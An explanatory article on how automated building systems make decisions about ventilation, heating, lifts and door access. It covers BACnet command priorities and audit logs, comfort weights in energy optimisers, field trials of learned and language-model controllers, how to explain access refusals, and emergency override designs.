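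Many large buildings connect their equipment through BACnet, a communication standard from ASHRAE, a US-based society of heating and cooling engineers. BACnet settles conflicts between commands by a fixed rule. Small buildings often have no central system to trace. NIST reports that 60% of US commercial buildings larger than about 4,600 square metres have a building automation system, compared with 13% of smaller ones.

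### Sixteen slots for one fan

In BACnet, several sources may command the same value, such as a fan speed, valve position or temperature setpoint. The OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* mentions schedules, facility managers and service technicians as sources that may compete. Each such value has a priority array with 16 slots, and each source writes its command to a slot. The equipment follows the command in the lowest-numbered filled slot, or uses a preset default if every slot is empty.

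Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels* (2022) lists the slots that have standard purposes. Slot 1 is for manual life-safety commands, slot 2 for automatic ones, slot 5 for critical equipment and slot 8 for a human operator. Slot 6 enforces minimum on and off times. A compressor that has just started may therefore keep running for some minutes after an operator switches it off at slot 8, and the operator could easily think the button is broken.

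*Command prioritization*, a manual from the controller maker Beckhoff, explains that a source releases its slot by writing NULL. NULL means "no command", not zero, so an operator who tries to clear an override by writing 0% will stop the fan instead.

The same rule covers a controller's own program. In an official interpretation of the standard, ASHRAE (2024) quotes the requirement to apply the priorities to local actions as well as to commands from the network.

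Suppose the fourth-floor fan has a default speed of 50%. An optimiser, software that tries to cut energy use, writes to slot 12. The building operator writes to slot 8, and the fire system writes to slot 2 to keep the fan from spreading smoke.

| Time | Event | Slot 2 | Slot 8 | Slot 12 | Fan speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | No commands | – | – | – | 50% |
| 14:00 | Optimiser writes 30% | – | – | 30% | 30% |
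| 14:20 | Operator writes 80% | – | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| 14:45 | Optimiser writes 20% | – | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 15:05 | Fire system writes 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 15:30 | Fire system releases its slot | – | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 17:00 | Operator releases slot | – | – | 20% | 20% |
| 18:00 | Optimiser releases slot | – | – | – | 50% |

The operator's command outranks the optimiser's without erasing it, and the optimiser can keep changing its own slot while the override is in place. When the operator releases slot 8 at 17:00, the fan drops to 20%, a speed it had not run at earlier that day. The worker who complains at 17:30 is reacting to the effect of a command the optimiser issued at 14:45.

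Forgetting to release a slot causes the opposite problem. If the operator leaves at 17:00 without writing NULL, the fan will run at 80% all night and perhaps for months. The optimiser's log would still list commands for low fan speeds, none of which took effect. A reviewer therefore needs the resulting fan speed as well as the commands.

The reviewer often has to go back another step. A temperature controller may have set the fan speed to reach a setpoint of 26°C, and the optimiser may have commanded that setpoint. The fan's priority array would lead only to the temperature controller, so the reviewer would also have to check the setpoint's own priority array.

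### What the array leaves out

At 17:30 the priority array shows 20% in slot 12 and nothing in any lower-numbered slot, but it does not show who wrote the 20%. Slot 12 has no fixed owner, and operators can configure each application's default slot, as Schneider Electric's *Setting default BACnet priority levels in EcoStruxure Building Operation* (2018) describes for one product. Two programs may even share a slot, and the later command then replaces the earlier one. This can easily happen at slot 16, where commands go if they don't specify a priority.

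The array also keeps no history. OPC Foundation's *ObjectType Description* defines it as the commands "in effect", so by 18:00 all the slots are empty, with no record that the operator intervened or that the fire system stopped the fan.

ASHRAE filled some of these gaps at the end of 2014, when it approved BACnet properties that record the source of a value. A second array identifies the device or network address that wrote to each slot, and a third contains the time of each command. In the example, the second array would identify the optimiser's server, but for the operator's command it might identify only a workstation that five people share. The employer would then need login records to find out who was using it.

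Even the time is easy to misread. According to an ASHRAE erratum (2020), after a release, the property Last_Command_Time shows when the release arrived, not when somebody issued the command that now applies. A reviewer checking at 17:30 would see 17:00 next to a fan speed of 20%, and could conclude that somebody, perhaps the operator, chose 20% at 17:00. The array of command times shows the correct time, 14:45.

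BACnet's audit objects, which ASHRAE approved in June 2018, can provide a history of commands. An Audit Reporter determines which objects and operations a device reports on, and an Audit Log stores the reports. According to *What the Audit Log Object Is*, a guide by the vendor Chipkin, the log combines reports from a command's sender and receiver into one timestamped record. With such a log, the reviewer could see all seven commands and releases from that afternoon. The log would include the reason the optimiser commanded 20% only if somebody had set up the optimiser to supply one.

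Merging two reports does not protect a log from whoever controls the device that stores it, although Chipkin calls this history "tamper-evident". Protecting it would take something like the hash chain and outside copy that protect a door log. The log may also have a fixed size and overwrite its oldest records when full, so a busy building could lose the evidence before anyone complains.

A landlord could buy equipment that supports audit logs and still have no log. Siemens' *Device Audit Logs* tells users to check that their device supports the function and has enough storage, and to choose how to collect the data, for example with a button or a periodic macro. Many controllers will also predate the audit log feature, or the authentication and authorization provisions that ASHRAE approved in November 2024.

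### What a degree of discomfort is worth

Suppose the log does lead to the optimiser. Its reason for slowing the fan will usually be a calculation that weighs energy against comfort. In a simple version, the optimiser picks the option with the lowest cost, where

cost = price × energy + *w* × discomfort

Here discomfort is measured in degree-hours, so a room that is one degree too warm for two hours scores 2. The weight *w* is the monetary cost assigned to each degree-hour.

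Suppose electricity costs 0.20 per kilowatt-hour one afternoon. Full cooling would use 10 kWh and cause no discomfort. Reduced cooling would use 4 kWh and leave the room one degree too warm for two hours.

- Full cooling costs 0.20 × 10 + *w* × 0 = 2.00.
- Reduced cooling costs 0.20 × 4 + *w* × 2 = 0.80 + 2*w*.

Reduced cooling has the lower total when 0.80 + 2*w* is less than 2.00, that is, when *w* is below 0.60. The room therefore gets warm if somebody has set *w* to 0.50 and stays cool if they have set it to 0.70.

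The worker could dispute the other numbers with evidence. A meter can show whether full cooling uses 10 kWh, and a thermometer on the desk can show whether the room was one degree too warm or three. But no measurement can show that 0.50 is the wrong value for *w*, because *w* expresses how much somebody thinks the worker's comfort is worth. A landlord who pays for electricity and works elsewhere has an obvious reason to prefer a low value. Because the dispute is really about this judgement, the decision record should include the value of *w*, who chose it, when, and why, and somebody must have the authority to change it.

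The record also needs to include the electricity price, because the same *w* can produce different decisions at different prices. With *w* at 0.80, the room gets full cooling when electricity costs 0.20. If the price doubles to 0.40, full cooling costs 4.00 and reduced cooling costs 3.20, so the room gets reduced cooling and becomes warm, although nobody has changed a setting.

The effect of *w* also depends on whether it applies to a room or to each person in it. Suppose each person's degree-hour counts for 0.10. Ten people in a room then have a combined weight of 1.00 and get full cooling at the original price, while someone working there alone has a weight of 0.10 and does not. Using less energy where few people benefit is sensible, but a night cleaner who always works alone would never get full cooling at that price.

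A real controller can make *w* harder to interpret. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of running a heat pump in an occupied house in Indiana. Model predictive control uses a model of the house to plan the next 24 hours, and replans every hour with new measurements. Reinforcement learning adjusts its behaviour to increase a reward the designers specify, and here it also planned with a model.

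The predictive controller chose a new weight every 12 hours. It looked for the lowest one at which a standard formula predicted that fewer than 10% of people would be dissatisfied with the temperature. The researchers then multiplied the result by 1.1 during the day and 0.2 at night, factors they had tuned by hand.

The learning controller had a fixed weight of $3 per degree-hour, also tuned by hand. With electricity at $0.15 per kWh, one degree-hour was worth a seemingly generous 20 kWh, but the controller kept the house at 18.3°C on average, below the occupants' scheduled average of 19.5°C. The $3 did not enter its hourly planning directly. It only influenced how the controller updated a separate set of internal weights, which were initially set by imitating the old thermostat. Recording only "*w* = $3" would have been accurate but misleading, so an operator of such a system should also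 store the internal weights in force that day.

### Long waits behind a good average

Lift assignment has a similar hidden choice. Suppose a dispatcher can serve ten waiting passengers in two ways. Under plan A, each waits 30 seconds. Under plan B, nine wait 20 seconds and one, on the top floor, waits 100. The averages are 30 and 28 seconds, so a dispatcher that minimises the average will choose plan B.

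The choice reverses if the dispatcher minimises the average of the squared waits. Plan A then scores 900 and plan B scores (9 × 400 + 10,000) / 10 = 1,360, so the dispatcher picks plan A. Squaring makes one long wait count for more than several short ones, and somebody has to decide how much more, as with *w*.

A tenant on the top floor can't use a building-wide average wait of 28 seconds to show a pattern of long waits for the lift. The record has to include the spread of waits for each floor and time of day, such as the longest wait and the wait that 95% of calls stay under. It should also link repeated calls by the same passenger. If the system sends a passenger on crutches to a lift at the far end of the lobby and the doors close too soon, the passenger has to call again. The log could then show two waits of 25 seconds, each apparently acceptable, for someone who spent over a minute trying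 to get a lift.

Some lifts also prioritise certain passengers by design. *AI in VT*, an Elevator World article submitted by the German firm ELFIN Technology, describes cameras that recognise a hospital bed in a lift, give clinical staff priority and block the lift for visitors. Few visitors would object if they knew the reason, but a visitor who sees only an unresponsive button can't tell a priority ride from a fault. The article gives no figures on how long visitors wait. BACnet has had object types for lifts since 2016, so a building could keep lift data alongside its other records, but the owner would still have to choose to report waits by floor.

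### Trials in occupied buildings

Most research on learned control of heating and cooling is done in simulation. Mulayim and colleagues found only 43 days of field tests of reinforcement learning in homes before their own. Two other recent trials also took place in real buildings. Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Office-in-the-Loop*, had GPT-4, a language model from 2023, choose temperature settings for an office in Yokohama. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, trained a controller on a simulated copy of a home in Madrid, then let it run the real heating.

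| | Indiana house | Yokohama office | Madrid home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Mulayim and colleagues | Sawada and colleagues | Manjavacas and colleagues |
| Test period | About a month of data per controller | Two winter periods, 38 days in all, including baseline days | 24 March to 5 April 2026 |
| Comparison | Ordinary thermostat control | Fixed setting of 23°C | None in the real home |
| Energy saved | 18.1% (predictive), 20.9% (learning) | 47.9%, or 35.0% with images of the office | Not measured |
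| Comfort | Predicted dissatisfied: 9.9% and 13.5%, against 7.3% before | Ratings 26.4% closer to neutral, or 25.9% with images | Mostly within the chosen range |
| What occupants could do | Set a temperature schedule, report discomfort | Rate the temperature | Set a range for each room, adjust it by hand |

A controller can save energy simply by keeping a house colder, so the energy figures need careful reading. When Mulayim and colleagues adjusted their comparison for indoor temperature, the learning controller's saving fell from 20.9% to 8.0%, and the predictive controller's fell from 18.1% to 11.3%. This suggests that more than half of the learning controller's saving came from a colder house. The unadjusted estimates are also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 38.3% for the learning controller.

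The 47.9% saving in Yokohama was measured against a crude baseline, a constant 23°C in automatic mode. The researchers did not randomly assign days to the methods, but a regression adjusting for outdoor temperature and occupancy still found a large reduction. The office was also a rented space in a larger building, so some of its heat may have come from neighbouring spaces.

Changing the heating in one part of a building can affect people in the rest of it, and field trials often fail to account for this. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulated a building with an optimiser in one quarter of the floor area during a five-day cold spell. Heating that quarter cost $1.83 less, but it was now cooler and drew heat through the walls, so heating the rest cost $1.21 more. The whole building therefore saved only $0.62.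 Of 80 papers on field trials in commercial buildings, 46 covered only part of a building, and none of those explicitly accounted for heat from the rest of the building.

In the simplest case, where prices barely change, the error relative to the true saving is α₁₂/α₁₀. Here α₁₂ measures how easily heat passes between the controlled zone and its neighbour, and α₁₀ measures how easily it passes from the controlled zone to the outdoors. A room with no outside wall has an α₁₀ of zero, so none of its apparent saving is real. In a block of flats with separate bills, the neighbours would pay the extra $1.21. They are decision subjects of a system that isn't installed in their homes, and they would have a hard time finding this out.

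### What the occupants could change

Occupants in all three trials had some influence, but not always in the way they might have expected. The Yokohama workers rated the temperature from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). GPT-4 chose new settings every two hours, and human operators checked them for safety. If nobody in an area sent a rating, the model sometimes switched off the heating while people were there, because ratings were its only sign of their presence.

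Giving the model a map of where people sat prevented this, but lowered the average saving from 47.9% to 35.0%. The map relied on Bluetooth signals from devices registered to workers, so people who didn't want to send ratings had to be tracked instead. An operator could avoid both problems by treating a missing rating as a request for the normal temperature.

In Indiana, the occupants could fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and they did so three times under the learning controller. The first report came on the second day, when the house had become too cold. For the other two, the setpoint and the indoor temperature were both 18°C, as set in the occupants' own schedule for that time. The controller had followed the schedule, so a review of its performance would have found nothing wrong, even though these occupants needed a different schedule.

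The Madrid occupants could change the settings by hand, but a heated floor responds slowly. When nothing seemed to happen, they sometimes made several adjustments in a row, despite advice from the researchers. Manjavacas and colleagues treat this as a disturbance that makes the controller's own effect harder to measure, which is fair for an experiment. But for someone who feels cold, the thermostat is the quickest way to contest the controller's decision. A message such as "heating on, expect a change in two hours" might have prevented some of the repeated adjustments.

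Conversation may eventually be a better way than a dial for people to express their comfort preferences. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review, includes a month-long study in a real office that collected 411 records of people discussing these preferences. But the researchers trained and tested their model on that data afterwards, so the model did not control the office.

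### Explaining a learned controller

A learned controller has no rule like C-7 that a reviewer could look up, so researchers try to explain its behaviour in other ways. Manjavacas and colleagues used SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributes to a model's output. Indoor temperature, humidity, and the time and date had the most influence, and direct sunlight mattered more than outdoor temperature.

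This may help an engineer check that the controller behaves sensibly, but it would not help an occupant much. The analysis describes the controller's general behaviour in the simulated home, not what it did on a particular evening in the real one. Heating setpoints also showed little influence in the analysis because they never changed during the simulation. An occupant who saw that chart could wrongly conclude that the thermostat did nothing.

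Sawada and colleagues found that a language model's settings were more stable when it was asked for reasons grounded in the sensor data, but this does not show that the stated reasons produced the settings. The review also covers a system that adds explanations to a building's energy management. Its explanations were better than before, but only in simulation.

Language models can also give different answers to the same question. In an early test in Yokohama, only about 30% of GPT-4's attempts ranked the rooms' needs consistently. For the trial, the researchers therefore ran each request ten times and used the most common answer. *ThermoLLM* (2026) criticises existing studies in this area for not showing how consistent their results are across runs. Newer models are probably more consistent, but a reviewer still can't count on reproducing a setting by running the request again, so the operator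 has to store the model's original answers.

Models built on physical quantities are easier to check. The learning controller in Indiana estimated how much the sun warmed the house, and that estimate drifted below zero, which would mean that sunshine cooled the rooms. The researchers could spot the mistake because the number had a physical meaning. The controller revised its estimates every night, so the operator would have to keep each night's version to trace a past command.

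For many complaints, a log of what the equipment did is more useful than an account of the controller's reasoning. When rooms in the Madrid home became too warm, the researchers found that the heating valves were closed and the temperature was still rising. Sunlight was the main cause, so a different controller would not have helped much, but a blind might have. The log has to include each valve's actual position, because the valves' wireless relays in Madrid sometimes lost their connection, which could leave a valve in the wrong position until the next command half an hour later.

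## Telling people they were refused, and why

A decision record helps the person affected only if they know a decision was made. Record 48213 contained the reason the electrician was refused entry, but the door showed only a red light.

Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, a study of EU law, call this kind of gap an informational asymmetry. They attribute part of it to AI models so complex that even their developers struggle to explain them. With a rule about badges, the operator usually has the reason but hasn't passed it on, which is much easier to fix. Dirutigliano and Baldini also argue that handing over data is not enough if people can't interpret it or act on it, so sending the electrician the raw log entry would not be much better than the red light.

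### What belongs at the door and what can wait

Somebody who has just been refused needs to know:

- that the system made a decision, and did not just break down
- what type of decision it was, such as a refusal for this evening or a lasting ban
- who is responsible for it
- what to do in the next few minutes
- how to dispute it

*What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, distinguishes six types of explanation for decisions made with AI. These types also suit decisions made by a plain badge reader without AI. Most of the information they cover can be sent later by letter.

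| Type | At the door | In a later letter |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale: why the system reached this result | One line based on the reason code | The rule, and how it applied to this person |
| Responsibility: who runs the system and who reviews its decisions | The operator's name and a contact | How long a review takes and what the reviewer will consider |
| Data: which information the system used | At most the disputed fact, such as an end date | The sources of the data, and when they were last updated |
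| Fairness: whether the system treats people equitably | Nothing | Error rates for different groups |
| Safety and performance: how accurate and reliable the system is | A notice if the reader is faulty | Test results and the match threshold |
| Impact: how the system affects people and society | Nothing | How the operator weighed the harm of wrongful refusals |

The guidance also separates explanations of a particular outcome from explanations of the process behind the system, such as how the operator tested it. Someone refused entry needs an explanation of the outcome, while process explanations matter more to a tenants' association asking whether the landlord should have bought the system.

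When an organisation explains who is responsible for a decision, the ICO accepts the name of a role or team instead of a person. This suits buildings, where the guard on duty changes every eight hours and may not want strangers to know their name. But someone has to be reachable through that contact at the time of the refusal. An email address that is only read on weekdays is adequate for disputing a decision, but it doesn't help a tenant who is locked out on a Saturday night.

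### From reason code to message

Door systems already have terms for the reasons they refuse people. ONVIF, an industry body that writes standards for connecting security equipment, lists seven basic reasons in its *AccessControl Service Spec*: a credential that is disabled, not yet active or expired; a wrong PIN; the wrong time; a lack of authorisation; and "Other". A later extension adds a failed second check, such as a fingerprint that doesn't match the card.

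BACnet, the standard that connects heating and cooling equipment, also covers doors. *Physical Access Control with BACnet*, a white paper by members of the BACnet working group (Isler, Mundt and colleagues, 2008), proposed 37 denial codes. Some describe reasons that a refused person might not guess. One means that the system disabled the badge after a period of inactivity, which could happen to somebody on parental leave. Another means that an outside process, perhaps a guard who has to confirm each entry, did not respond in time. The paper also proposed separate codes for a rule that forbids entry and for the absence of any rule that permits it, a distinction that a default refusal in Cedar can hide. Doors need not support every code, but according to Chipkin's *What the Access Point Object Is*, the 2024 edition of BACnet requires a door to report its most recent access event.

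These labels usually go to whoever manages the system. Zentra's *standard history events*, from the manual for a residential access product, explains that "Decline Outside Schedule" means the credential works at this reader but not at this time. For a credential that was not found, it advises checking that the weekly rules are set up properly, which the resident outside cannot do.

The table compares a bare signal with a message that an operator could write in advance for each code.

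| Case | Bare signal | Fuller message |
|---|---|---|
| Expired permission | Red light | "Entry refused. Your permission for this floor ended today at 18:00. If your job has been extended, call the managing agent's desk on 200. To dispute this, quote record 48213." |
| Unreadable credential | Red light | "We could not read your badge. Please try again. If it fails twice, press the button to speak to the desk." |
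| Watchlist alert in a shop | A guard tells the person to leave | "Our camera has suggested a match with somebody who is banned from this shop. It may be wrong. I can check the photograph with you over here, or give you the number of the team that reviews bans." |

In the second case, nobody has decided whether the person may enter, because the system never applied the permission rule. The ONVIF standard has separate signals for "access denied" and "try again", so a reader that shows red for both hides the difference. The standard also allows a text message, but a reader that does not support text will ignore it, so a landlord who wants messages at the door has to check that the reader has a screen before buying it.

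Neither list of codes has an entry for a watchlist alert, raised when a face resembles a banned person's. A vendor can add one, but the ONVIF standard requires any software that does not recognise the new code to treat it as "Other". A separate face-matching system may also send a door the command to refuse someone, and the standard does not require that command to include a reason. Trained staff will probably have to give the fuller message for a watchlist alert.

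### "Your pass would work if renewed"

The message gives the electrician a counterfactual reason: the door would have opened if the permission had not ended at 18:00. A person can dispute an end date, unlike a similarity score. The electrician knows about the email extending the job to 30 October, so they can spot the mistake and cite the email as evidence.

A counterfactual explanation works less well when the dispute is about a rule. The wheelchair user whose lift stops serving an upper floor at seven could receive the message "this lift would have taken you up before 19:00", which is accurate but which they already knew. Lawyers kept out of Madison Square Garden could learn that they would get in if their firms stopped suing the company. In both cases the counterfactual only helps people adapt to the rule. To challenge it, they need to know what the rule is for, who set it and who can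 change it.

A counterfactual can also be true and still fail, because a person may be refused for several reasons at once. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the US but is ineligible both because its assets are above the limit and because it owns a suitable home. A language model's explanation covered only the assets, so a family that followed it would reduce its assets, reapply and be refused again.

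The paper turns this into an exact test. A reason is a smallest set of facts that is enough for a refusal by itself. If Δ is the set of facts that the explanation cites and the person could change, then changing them can reverse the decision only if

Δ ∩ *R* ≠ ∅ for every reason *R*

The explanation has to include at least one fact from each reason. Suppose the electrician's safety training had also lapsed, so the reasons were {permission ended} and {training lapsed}. If the message cited only the permission, the electrician would renew it and get another red light. The person's request stays fixed in this test, so "you could have entered the lobby" does not count as a solution for someone who works on the ninth floor.

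Arunkumar V applied the test to seven sets of rules from software access control and US benefits. In six of them, when a refusal had two or more reasons, acting on only one was not enough in at least 95% of cases. In the seventh, the reasons always had a fact in common, so acting on one was enough. These figures count every possible combination of facts, not real applicants, and none of the rules came from a building. Still, the ONVIF standard looks likely to cause the same problem, because it requires a device to send only one reason even when several apply, and lets the device choose which. An operator can check the other rules before writing the message, or at least add that other reasons may apply.

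When a person can't change any of the facts behind a refusal, advice on what to change wastes their time. The message should tell them how to ask for a review instead.

### What a reason gives away

Security staff have good reason to prefer a plain red light to an explanation. Suppose somebody finds a badge in the street and tries it at 22:00. They would learn from "Not permitted at this time" that the badge is active and that they should come back in the morning. They would learn from "Wrong PIN" that they need only the PIN. If a door displayed its similarity score, an impostor could try different disguises and keep whichever scored best. A thief who learns that the shop's cameras matched them may send a friend next time.

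Leaving refusals unexplained can also weaken security. Xu et al. (2017) studied how administrators of computer systems deal with "access denied" problems. Administrators who had too little feedback to understand the cause resorted to trial and error, and often granted too much access. A facilities manager who keeps getting unexplained complaints about one door could easily do the same by giving every contractor access at all hours.

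How much a reason helps an attacker also depends on what else protects the door. *MetaPermit* (2026) tested this with AI agents whose actions pass through a fixed set of permission rules. In 70 attack cases, some agents received only a generic denial, while others learned which condition had failed. No attack succeeded in either group. After a first denial, agents that learned the failed condition still completed the user's task in 50% of cases, compared with 32.5% for those that received the generic denial. This is encouraging but weak evidence for buildings, where an intruder can borrow a badge or follow somebody through the door.

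Research on limiting what feedback reveals goes back at least to *Know Why Your Access Was Denied*, a 2004 technical report by Kapadia and Sampemane, with Roy Campbell. Their system, Know, was designed for rules that depend on changing conditions, such as the time of day or the temperature of a room. It represents the rules as an ordered binary decision diagram, a branching series of yes-or-no tests that ends in "allow" or "refuse", and uses cost functions to help choose which way of gaining access to suggest. A second set of rules, the meta-policy, controls what the system may disclose about the first. A landlord's meta-policy might allow messages about opening hours and end dates but hide anything about the watchlist. *Cue* (2010) later proposed feedback that suggests alternatives to refused users when the access rules are written in a particular, widely used language.

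Chowdary and Sural (2026), in *EXTree*, measured how much such a system can keep secret and still work. EXTree arranges the rules as a tree, gives each fact a score for how hard it is to change, and searches for a low-scoring set of changes that would lead to access. Any route that involves a hidden condition gets an infinite score, so the system never suggests it. The table gives results for one artificial set of 1,000 rules.

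| Share of conditions visible | Refusals with an explanation |
|---|---|
| 80% or more | 100% |
| 70% | 82% |
| 60% | 59% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 40% | 13% |
| 30% or less | 0% |

An operator could therefore hide a few sensitive conditions with little effect on everyone else, at least with rules like these. The searches are also fast enough, taking about 10 milliseconds or less on average. But a correction with a low cost score is not always sensible advice. In the paper's example, a human resources manager is refused, and the lowest-scoring correction is to move to the finance department, though the name of someone to contact would probably be more useful.

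### Fuller reasons after an identity check

Most of the security objection concerns strangers, so the operator can disclose more once it knows who the person is. Anyone holding the badge could see the refusal, a contact and a record number. After showing identification at the desk, the electrician would also get the reason, the end date and the time of the last update. A reviewer would see everything, including the match threshold and any watchlist entry. The design in Chowdary and Sural allows this in principle because it can show different facts to different people, although their experiment hid the same facts from everyone.

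The operator could also send the detailed reason to the phone number on file. A thief at the door wouldn't see the reason, and the badge's owner would find out that somebody had tried to use it. This doesn't work for visitors and shoppers, who have no number on file. A shop could let shoppers show an identity document and not copy it, so that they don't have to give the shop more data to correct its mistake.

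How much to tell someone on a watchlist depends on why they were listed. A shop that bans somebody for stealing wants that person to know about the ban and stay away, so it gains little from secrecy. US regulators have required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to notify people. But if a tenant has asked the landlord to keep out a violent former partner, a full explanation could reveal that the tenant lives there and made the request. The desk should then confirm only that the person may not enter, and a reviewer can examine the watchlist entry in private.

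Much of the harm from secrecy also falls on innocent people, because most watchlist alerts can be false. If staff refuse to mention the watchlist, those people cannot know there is a photograph to dispute.

### Being stopped in front of other people

The way staff deliver a refusal can do harm that no later correction undoes. If a guard accuses a shopper of theft at the entrance, neighbours or colleagues may see it, but they won't see the apology the shop emails to the shopper a week later. The shopper may also avoid the shop even after the ban is lifted.

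Staff can reduce this harm by walking over, speaking quietly and offering to step aside with the person before they mention the reason. They should describe the alert as a possible match, which is all the camera has produced, and avoid words like "thief". A public display should show only that the person needs to contact the desk, because "Permission ended" may reveal to a whole queue that somebody has lost their job or their flat.

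A notice also has to reach people who cannot see, hear or read it. A red light is no use to a blind tenant and may be ambiguous to a colour-blind one. An intercom excludes deaf visitors, and a screen mounted at standing height may be unreadable from a wheelchair. A door that combines a light, a distinct sound, short text and a way to reach a person by voice or typing would cover most of these cases. The ICO asks organisations to consider children and vulnerable groups in particular when they explain decisions, and treats staff as a separate audience because they have to pass the explanation on.

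Reason codes make translation fairly easy. An operator who supports all 37 BACnet codes in five languages needs 185 short messages, which people can write and check once. The system then picks the right one for each refusal and fills in the date and record number. A message like "credential not provisioned" is hardly more helpful than a red light, so plain wording matters in every language.

### Checking generated explanations

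A language model could write a friendlier message than a template and answer follow-up questions. *LLMAC* (2026) has the language model decide the access request as well as explain the decision. But a fluent explanation may be wrong, or may leave out the reason that matters. A small change of wording can also mislead. If "permission ended" becomes "access revoked", the electrician may think somebody has made a complaint.

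Arunkumar V gave 20 language models the rules and a refused request, and had them write a short explanation of each refusal. Most refusals had several reasons. With the most capable models, 92% to 99% of explanations cited enough facts that some change to them would reverse the decision. With the smallest models, 23% to 70% did. When a refusal had four or more reasons, the most capable models averaged 84%. Asking for every applicable rule helped the weaker models considerably. Without access to the rules, one model that had scored 97% fell to 58%, so an operator should not ask a chatbot to explain a refusal without giving it the rules.

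Having a second model check the first model's explanations can work, but the result depends on what the second model is asked. Three models each rated between 84% and 89% of the explanations as correct or nearly so, and their ratings hardly distinguished helpful explanations from unhelpful ones. The best of the three did far better when asked whether acting on the explanation would work, rating a helpful explanation above an unhelpful one about 97% of the time.

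With explicit rules, an operator can run that check exactly by copying the decision record, changing the facts that the message cites, and running the rules again. For the electrician, it would change the end date to 30 October and check whether the engine now opens the door. If the engine still refuses because of lapsed training, the message is incomplete. It is safer to take the reasons from the rules and use the language model only for the wording. *Euclid-MCP* (2026) describes a rule engine that can provide such reasons directly. When queried about why an intern could not deploy code, it returned that the intern's role allowed only reading code and running tests, and that no other role passed on the missing permission.

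Nobody can rerun a guard's judgement. When Sainsbury's staff ejected the wrong shopper, a message generated from the camera's match would have accurately described someone else. Staff therefore have to check that the alert concerns the person in front of them before giving a reason. The operator should also store the exact message or a note of what the guard said, because anyone who disputes the decision will be responding to those words.

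## Fallbacks and overrides that work at once

A guard kept the ninth-floor door shut at 18:44 on a Wednesday, and a reviewer opened record 48213 the next morning. Few appeals are reviewed sooner, but the electrician had already lost an evening's work. Other people can lose much more by waiting. A tenant who can't get home on a freezing night, a driver who can't leave a locked car park or an elderly person in a flat at 31°C needs help within minutes. If a reviewer agrees with them a week later, they may get an apology and some money, but only after a night outside or in the heat.

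Lift rescues suggest how fast a fallback or an override could be. According to Nanjing Administration for Market Regulation's *2022年四季度南京市电梯质量安全风险监测报告*, rescuers in the last quarter of 2022 took 10.3 minutes on average to reach people trapped in the city's lifts, and another 4.9 minutes to free them. They handled 2,033 breakdowns in a city with 133,116 lifts. Given these times, a landlord who leaves a tenant locked out over a weekend cannot easily argue that nobody could have come sooner.

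### Getting in another way

| Pattern | Who may use it | What to record | How people can abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second credential, such as a card as well as a face | Anyone with permission for the door | Which credential opened the door | Lending or stealing the weaker one |
| Staffed intercom | Anyone at the door | Who answered, what they checked, what they decided | Telling a plausible story |
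| Temporary access | Somebody whom staff have checked | Who issued it, why, for which door, until when | Renewing it again and again |
| Break-glass access | Named staff in an emergency | User, time, stated reason, result of the later review | Snooping, or using it for convenience |
| Exit that needs no permission | Everyone inside | Time and door, usually not the person | Leaving with stolen goods, or letting others in |
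| Door that unlocks in a power cut | Anyone nearby | Time of the power cut and of each opening | Cutting the power |
| Door that stays locked in a power cut | Keyholders outside, everyone inside | Who holds a key | Copying the key |

A second credential helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. A PIN would help with a scratched badge or a face the camera did not recognise, but it would not have let the electrician in, because the system would have looked up the same outdated end date.

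Suppose a door accepts either a badge or a face scan, and each system wrongly rejects one authorized person in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both systems will reject about one person in 10,000, but if both depend on the same server, neither will work when it goes down. Accepting either credential also gives an impostor two chances to get in. If each system wrongly accepts an impostor once in 1,000 attempts, an impostor who tries both will get in about twice in 1,000.

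A staffed intercom can deal with outdated data and bad rules as well, because a person can consider evidence the system doesn't have, such as an email extending a job. The person who answers needs the authority to open the door and something to check the caller against, such as a lease or the photograph on file. Without these, they can only take a message. A short list of acceptable evidence also makes staff less likely to judge callers by accent or clothing.

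Temporary access limits the damage if staff let in the wrong person. The guard could have phoned a duty manager, who could have read the email and opened the ninth floor to the electrician until 22:00. If the email had been forged, the forger would have had access to one floor for one evening, and the log would have shown who let them in. The pass should expire automatically. So should a manual command to a fan, which can otherwise stay in BACnet's priority array for months.

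### Break-glass access

Break-glass access is named after the pane that people smash to reach a fire alarm or an emergency key. Hospitals use it for electronic records. A doctor can open a patient's file that they normally couldn't access after entering a reason, and somebody later checks whether the reason was good. In a building, it could let a caretaker into a flat when water is coming through the ceiling below.

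The system opens the door as soon as the caretaker identifies themselves and gives a reason. It also alerts a second person immediately and limits access to that flat and to perhaps 30 minutes. The next working day, someone other than the caretaker compares the stated reason with other evidence, such as the neighbour's call or the plumber's invoice. The tenant should also get a notice, since they know best whether anything is missing and whether there was a leak.

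Reviewing an override afterwards deters misuse only by people who have something to lose, such as a job. Break-glass access therefore suits named staff but not unknown visitors, who need the intercom.

Misuse can be deliberate, as when an employee looks into a former partner's flat. More often, people probably start using the emergency route because their ordinary permissions are too narrow. At ten minutes each, sixty reviews would take a manager ten hours, and the manager would soon be approving them unread. The operator should therefore count the uses for each door. If cleaners use the emergency route for the same store room every Tuesday, they need an ordinary permission for it.

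### Getting out, and doors without power

Fire codes in many countries require that people can leave an occupied building without a key, a badge or special knowledge. Entry may require permission, but a handle or push bar on the inside releases the latch mechanically, regardless of the software's decision. A thief can leave this way too, so an alarm and a camera at the door discourage misuse without delaying anyone. Some US codes allow certain doors to stay locked for 15 seconds after somebody pushes the bar, as long as the lock releases at once when the fire system triggers or the power fails.

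Software can still trap people in a building whose exits all meet code. Someone may step out of a lift into a small lobby where every office door has a badge reader. If the lift then stops responding to calls and the lobby has no unlocked route to the stairs, that person is stuck, even though the front door downstairs opens for everyone.

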